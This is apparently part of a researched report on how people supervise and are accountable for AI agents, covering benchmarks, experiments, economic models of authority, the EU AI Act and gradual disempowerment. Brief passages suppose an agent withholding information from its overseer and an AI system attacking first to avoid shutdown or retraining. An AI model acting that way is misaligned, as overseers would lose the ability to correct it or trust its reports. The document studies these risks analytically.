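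Opening all three channels gave worse results than the best single channel in five of the six kinds of task, although some of the gaps were small. In the sixth kind, where the goal changed along the way, the combination rescued 44% of failures and the best single channel rescued 33%, but there were only 18 such tasks.

How the simulated person behaved could matter more than whether a person took part. Wu and colleagues wrote three personas for each area without changing what the person knew or could do. The gap in success between the best and worst persona was 63 points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding, but less than 7 in the three service areas.

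The benchmark provides limited evidence about real supervisors. By default, GPT-4.1 both played the people and judged the results. A simulated person doesn't get tired, take breaks or approve a request without reading it, so the benchmark leaves out the automation bias that weakens real supervision. Human reviewers checked a sample of the scenarios but did not play the supervisors. The five models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer models may fail less often on their own or make better use of help.

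The researchers also designed the tasks so that a person would be useful. The simulated person often held facts or requirements that the agent could learn only from her, so part of the gain comes from giving the agent information it lacked. The clinic's unmentioned shared phones are an example of this real benefit. But a clinic could get some of it more easily by writing better instructions, which the benchmark did not test.

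### Real people with one agent

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 participants in the United States to work for 40 minutes with either another person or an AI agent. Each team made advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, could send messages, edit the text, and choose or generate images in the same workspace as its partner. Only the person could submit an advertisement, so she had the final say, as the clinic manager does. Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a person or an AI agent.

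People working with an agent each submitted about 5.8 advertisements, 50% more than the 3.9 per person in pairs of people. However, a pair of people together submitted about 7.7, a third more than one person with an agent. In quantity, then, the agent replaced part of a second worker. Pairs of people also had to agree before submitting, which may have slowed them down. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 5.8 advertisements the person would have made without the agent.

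Independent raters scored the text from human–AI teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the images 0.14 points lower. The teams' texts were also more alike, which could be a problem for a company that wants a range of ideas.

Ju and Aral then ran almost 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them about 4.9 million times. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of team in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long readers spent on the report. Ads with better text got more clicks, about 3.5% more for each point on the raters' scale. But the human–AI teams' advantage in text was a third of a point, which should have raised clicks by about 1%, too little to show up in the overall comparison.

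Working with an agent changed how people worked more than it changed results in the market. People with an agent sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs. The agent wrote 58% of the text, while a human partner wrote 50%. A larger share of the messages people sent to agents dealt with the task, such as instructions and plans, and a smaller share with feelings or rapport. Within human–AI teams, people who wrote more about the task produced better advertisements, and those who delegated more got better text but submitted fewer advertisements. These last two findings are correlations, and people who already knew how to use AI may have done several of these things at once.

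The agent's personality also affected quality. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, studied 1,258 people who worked with agents prompted to have different personalities. The number of people, the dates and the task match the human–AI half of the larger experiment, so this is probably not independent evidence. The three strongest pairing effects were all harmful. For example, extraverted people's advertisements were 0.39 standard deviations worse when they worked with an agent prompted to be conscientious. In all three pairings, the agent took direction slightly more and questioned its partner slightly less, which may have contributed to the lower quality.

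### Groups with several people

A bot can help a group with a task it could not do itself. In 2017, Shirado and Christakis tested bots in networks of people who had to coordinate their choices. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) write in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that a small share of randomly behaving bots can significantly improve human coordination on networks.

An invented example shows how randomness could help. Four clinic employees sit in a row, and neighbours must take lunch at different times so that one can cover for the other. They currently go early, late, late and early, so the two in the middle clash. If the second switches to early, she clashes with the first instead, and the third has the same problem with the fourth. No single switch reduces the number of clashes. But if the first is a bot that randomly switches to late, the second clashes with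 both neighbours and moves to early. The order is then late, early, late and early, with no clashes.

The comparison with the better of two members makes little sense here, because a random bot has no useful score of its own and helps through its effect on the others. A human member may help in the same way by asking an awkward question that makes the agents reconsider a plan. But in these networks the people did the task and nobody directed the bots, so the result is only an analogy for supervision.

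Other experiments have tested groups in which each person sends an agent to act for her. They use the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round. If the group's contributions reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it.

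A player who contributes 2 every round pays 20 and keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player has only a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. The group does best by cooperating, but each player would like the others to pay.

| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Agents that people chose from a ready-made set | 15 | 87% |
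| Agents whose rules people set themselves | 8 | 88% |
| People mixed with agents from successful groups | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment device, because a person has to choose its strategy before seeing what the others do and cannot change it in anger or when tempted to stop paying. With so few groups, however, the difference between 67% and 87% could easily be due to chance. Payoffs also varied more between players when agents took part.

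A larger experiment gave a less favourable result. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) tested 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80 and the risk of loss was 50%. Each group played twice, without knowing beforehand that there would be a second game. Participants who used agents could reprogram them between games.

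When players could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round, groups with agents contributed more than groups that played directly but did not reach the target significantly more often. When players could also contribute 1 or 3, 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target in both games, and groups with agents did so significantly less often.

"Lack precision" in the title refers to groups paying in more or less than the target of 80. With three options, groups with agents paid in an average of 92 in the first game, wasting 12. After reprogramming, the average was almost exactly 80, but many groups could still have fallen short. Falling just short is the worst result in this game. If all four members pay 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each has an even chance of keeping 40, or 20 on average. But if the group stops at 78, its members have an average of 20.50 left and an even chance of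 losing it, so they keep only 10.25 on average.

People who played directly could see the total and adjust their last payments. Those who delegated could program their agent to respond to the total, but could not step in during the game. This may have kept them from giving in to temptation and abandoning their plan, but it also kept them from correcting the plan when it was slightly wrong. The clinic manager faces the same trade-off when she decides which of her own rules she may override during a run.

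### Where the results conflict

In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, agents usually did better with a person. In the earlier experiments covered by Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI alone outperformed the person alone. The results may differ because the benchmark's agents often failed alone and their partner had information or authority that they lacked, while in most of the earlier experiments the person mainly contributed a second opinion.

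On this reading, both support the expectation that a person helps when she contributes something the AI lacks. The bird experiment fits, since people there had more skill than the AI. In Ju and Aral's study, pairs of people also chose better images than people paired with an agent that was weak at judging them. If AI improves at a task and the person has no extra information, her corrections are more likely to do harm. This is an inference from experiments with older systems, and better agents might also make better use of what people tell them.

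The evidence on creative work is harder to reconcile. Vaccaro and colleagues found a possible gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone, and the benchmark found gains over AI alone in coding and research. Ju and Aral found that human-AI pairs produced better text but worse images than human pairs, with no overall difference in how the work performed in the market. These results use three different comparisons, so none refutes another, but they can't be combined into one estimate of what a person contributes.

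None of these experiments had real people directing many capable agents for days. Participants in the meta-analysis mostly judged single cases, Ju and Aral's participants worked with one agent for 40 minutes, and the people in the benchmark were simulated. The delegates in the collective-risk games followed simple rules. Sumner's translation of Bun with up to 64 agents comes closer, but nobody ran the same project without him for comparison.

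A direct test would randomly assign similar projects to agents alone, to the same agents with a person, and to people without agents. Judges would score the results without knowing which group produced them, and the researchers would weigh the scores against the hours the person spent. One group of agents working alone should receive a written account of everything the person knows, to separate the value of her information from that of her supervision. The projects would have to last long enough for her to learn the agents' weaknesses, and for her to stop checking their work.

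## Who holds power and who answers for the outcome

A manager who has stopped checking her agents' work can still overrule them, but in practice the agents make the decisions. Economists described this split between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (control over the decision) long before anyone supervised AI agents.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who hires a subordinate to find and carry out a project. At first all the projects look alike, and some would do serious damage. The principal has probability *E* of learning what each project would yield, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort.

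If the principal is informed, she picks the project that suits her best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If she isn't, a project of her own choosing might be one of the damaging ones, so she accepts the subordinate's proposal. An uninformed subordinate proposes nothing. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose the clinic's agents make 100 proposals an hour and the manager has time to check 10, so *E* is 0.1. If the agents know everything relevant, *e* is 1 and their choices stand in 90% of cases, even though the manager keeps the right to refuse all 100.

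A choice that she approves unread can still be a good one. Let *B* be the value to the principal of her own favourite project, and *α* the fraction of that value she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

For the clinic manager, this comes to 0.91*B* if *α* is 0.9 and 0.55*B* if *α* is 0.5. Checking 20 proposals an hour instead of 10 would add 0.01*B* in the first case and 0.05*B* in the second, so her checks help most on tasks where the agents would often choose differently from her.

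Aghion and Tirole also consider urgency. When the principal can investigate only after receiving a proposal, a short deadline makes her investigate less and approve more. In another variant, the subordinate starts without approval and the principal can cancel the project later. She cancels only if the project would harm her more than canceling it would. A person on the loop faces much the same choice when deciding whether to stop agents halfway through a job.

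One conclusion of Aghion and Tirole's model probably does not carry over to AI agents. In the model, subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. A firm therefore does best when each boss has more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because they show more initiative when she leaves them alone. A software agent is unlikely to reduce its effort for this reason. Without that effect, the same equations imply that a firm should stop adding agents sooner, when the next one's contribution would be worth less than the attention it needs.

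The economists suggest measuring real authority by counting how often a boss overrules her subordinates, and correcting for proposals the subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. The measure needs a further correction for AI agents, because a high approval rate, like that for Claude Code's permission prompts, may only mean that most proposals are good.

### What the person and the agents can each do

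The person and the agents have different kinds of power over the work.

| The person can | The agents can |
|---|---|
| Set the goal and change it | Turn the goal into tasks and fill its gaps with guesses |
| Grant and withdraw permissions | Act many times within a permission before she looks |
| Stop, delete or replace any agent | Work in large numbers and around the clock |
| Find out what happens outside the computer | Read every file and message in the project |
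| Refuse any proposal | Choose which proposals and facts reach her |

Formally, the manager has far more power than the agents. None of them can dismiss her, and she or the clinic owns the accounts they depend on. But she has to decide to use her powers, usually based on information from the agents, and the agents keep acting whenever she does nothing. Her power to delete them also weakens over time, because once nobody at the clinic remembers how to run the bookings without them, deleting them would close the front desk.

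Choosing which options to present is a form of power that is easy to overlook. If the orchestrator considers twenty hosting companies and shows the manager three, it has ruled out seventeen before she makes the final choice. The orchestrator may also hold most of the power among the agents, since it assigns the sub-agents' tasks and its report may be the only one the manager reads.

In the model, a subordinate may have a reason to keep the boss uninformed. Let *β* be the fraction of his best outcome that he gets on average when she chooses. Helping her become informed benefits him only if *β* is greater than *e*. If *β* is 0.6 and *e* is 0.9, he does better by keeping quiet. An AI agent could withhold information for the same reason if it had aims of its own, but a summary that is simply too short leaves the manager just as uninformed.

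### Providers, firms, users and bystanders

People other than the manager also have power over her agents. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) distinguishes three levels of control over a commercial language model. The provider chooses values and trains the model towards them. The firm that deploys it writes prompts and designs the workflow. The user asks questions and judges the answers. The firm and the user can steer the model only within the limits of its training, which they can neither see nor renegotiate. In this "stacked delegation", as Park calls it, managers delegate judgement to a system whose limits another company sets, yet remain responsible for the decisions.

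Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after the training that aligns each model with its developer's values. In 20 two-option business scenarios, this training made Llama much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. The commercial models were at least as rigid. The training also changed which stakeholders Llama favoured. In Park's mathematical model, bringing a system to even odds between two options takes about three times as large a departure from its default when it starts at 99% support for one option as when it starts at 90%.

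The comparison before and after training covers only Llama, so the evidence about why GPT and Claude are rigid is indirect. Rigidity can also protect people outside the firm. A clinic owner who wants to hide a data leak should not be able to get the agents to help by rewording the request.

A user may have even less power than the manager. The receptionist might have a button for approving messages but no access to the settings that determine which messages need approval. Bystanders have no role in the system. A patient's sister who reads a text about an HIV test on the family phone never agreed to deal with the agents and may not know they exist. She can't stop them, and the patient can only complain or go to court after the harm is done.

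### A market where everyone had an agent

Firms and individuals may also differ in how good an agent they can afford. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how people fare with a weaker agent. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and the answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the chat platform Slack. Nobody could intervene, and deals did not need human approval, a setup Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

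The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. Employees learned only at the end how the runs differed and which one was real. In the real run, where all agents used Opus, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

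| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | No |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1–7) | 0.22 points higher | No |

The median price was $12, so a weaker agent cost its owner about a fifth of a typical price on each deal. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Employees could not make up the difference with tougher instructions. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got higher prices, but almost entirely because their opening prices were higher.

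Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Twenty-eight employees had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. The average fairness ratings for the deals were almost identical, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

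The price differences are better supported than the claim that nobody noticed them. With only 28 participants, the true share who would prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%, which means many of them may have sensed a difference. They were also volunteers from the company that sells both models.

Outside an experiment, people would be even less likely to notice, because they would have no second run to compare with. If the clinic's agent negotiates with a text-message provider's stronger agent, the manager will see a price that looks reasonable. She can reject it, but she won't know what price a better agent would have got.

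### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system causes harm, people may blame someone who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, the part built to fold up in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

Her first case is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room and the plant's managers had left a clogged pipe in service for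 weeks.

After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, much of the criticism fell on the pilots, who had failed to recover from a stall after the autopilot disconnected. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a crash results from a bad handover, the machine is not at fault under the rules, so only the pilot is left to blame.

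The third case is closer to supervising AI agents. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors declined to charge the company in 2019. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

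The safety driver was partly to blame, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Research on vigilance suggests that few people can do the job Uber gave her well for long, so she shared responsibility with the people who designed the job.

Sometimes people blame the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after long inquiries had traced it to the software. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it. She chose well-known accidents and studied mainly how people perceived them, so her cases show that the pattern exists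 but not how common it is.

An agent society can easily produce the same pattern. Suppose the clinic manager approves 200 actions in an afternoon and one of them leaks a diagnosis. The log will show her name next to the approval, but not that the orchestrator had left the type of visit out of its summary.

### Human oversight as an alibi, and the case for naming someone

Laws that require human oversight could make this worse. Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement.

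Green makes two objections to human oversight policies. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them, for reasons such as automation bias. Second, the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable, while vendors and agencies shift responsibility to frontline staff. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopts it.

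There is still a good case for naming a responsible person. Software cannot explain itself to a court or lose a professional licence, and Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable. Without a named person, a patient may face what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to the harm that each can blame another. Someone who knows she will have to explain a leak also has a reason to ask beforehand for better tools, fewer agents or more time.

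The person who is named does not have to bear the whole loss. The clinic manager could explain what happened and have the power to change it, while the clinic or its suppliers compensate the patient. Aghion and Tirole mention a standard argument that principals should be liable because they can intervene and their agents often can't pay. An AI agent usually has no money of its own.

They also report that a growing number of legal specialists think liability should reflect real authority, so that a director with fewer activities to oversee bears more of it. This would be fair to a manager who has to watch fifty AI agents, but it would also let a firm reduce its liability by overloading its supervisors. To prevent this, the law could transfer the liability it lifts from the manager to the firm that decided how many agents she had to watch.

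### Article 14 and the Singapore Consensus

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
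- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, an organisation using a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee it. These rules probably wouldn't cover the clinic's booking program, but they would cover a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency.

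The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

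In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies who the overseer should be. Article 26 does set criteria for choosing the overseer, but it leaves the choice to the organisation, which could appoint someone who already has a full-time job. Article 14 only partly answers Green's objection, because it requires that people be able to notice errors and reverse decisions but does not require a test of how many errors they catch.

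The 2026 Singapore Consensus deals with AI agents more directly, but has no legal force. It came out of a conference in May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and universities. Its companion report on agents acknowledges that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. The contributors want humans to make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Live monitoring, batch reviews and other AI systems would supplement these decisions.

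The Consensus also divides the duties. Developers build the means of oversight, and the organisation that deploys the agents chooses which to use. Whoever runs the orchestrator oversees all the sub-agents, and whoever controls the computers the agents run on undoes what the agents have done when necessary. At the clinic, the manager might decide which messages need approval while a cloud company restores the database. This division suits an agent society better than Article 14, which describes one system and its overseers. However, the Consensus acknowledges that methods for attributing responsibility for agents' failures are still at an early stage.

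They also recommend giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. This saves supervisors' attention, but people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. A supervisor who rarely sees a mistake may have lost the ability to spot one by the time the agents have proved reliable, so the decision to give them more freedom should depend on her record of catching errors as well as on their performance.

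### Losing influence without a takeover

Rules for individual systems may not protect people's influence over society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose this influence even if AI never suddenly seizes power. Companies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to consider what people want. States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since they depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them.

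Competition drives the loss of human influence. A clinic that lets agents work unchecked can charge less than one that pays someone to supervise them, so the second clinic comes under pressure to drop supervision too. Losses in one area can spread to others, for example when companies that employ few people use their wealth to influence legislation. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss could become irreversible. They propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's means of control.

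Critics object that the argument depends on people keeping their votes and property for a long time yet failing to use them. If AI systems do what their owners want, they could warn people about the danger and help them organise against it. People could also live on income from capital without working, as some shareholders already do. Supporters reply that each person may get good advice and still be unable to stop a race that everyone else has joined, and that many people own little capital.

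Current evidence does not settle the dispute. The paper describes a mechanism and draws historical comparisons, but it does not estimate how likely the process is or how fast it would happen. Users are increasingly willing to let coding agents act without approval, which fits the paper's argument but would also fit the harmless explanation that people stop checking tools that work.

### Legal rights as a reason to cooperate

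In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Salib and Goldstein propose giving legal rights to future AI systems that pursue their own goals and are powerful enough to threaten people. Most other proposals for keeping people in charge restrict what AI systems may do. Under current law, people may switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, so it has a reason to attack first, and people who expect this have a reason to act even sooner. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

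Salib and Goldstein would let these AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Both sides could then profit from repeated trade, which an attack would end. In an invented example, a system could seize goods worth 10 units by attacking, or gain 1 unit a year by trading. If it values later gains as much as early ones, trading is better as long as it expects to continue for more than ten years.

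The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. If the system comes to need people less and gains only 0.1 units a year, it has to expect more than a hundred years of trade. Rights could also speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because AI systems that own property could accumulate wealth and use it to influence institutions. A system with legal claims against its owner might also be harder to stop. The clinic manager, for example, would have to check whether deleting an agent would break a contract.

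Letting AI systems own property would also change who pays for harm. A system that leaked a patient's diagnosis could compensate the patient from its own property, which would weaken one reason for making the clinic pay. But a company could then assign its riskiest work to an agent that owned almost nothing, and a patient who won in court might still get no money.
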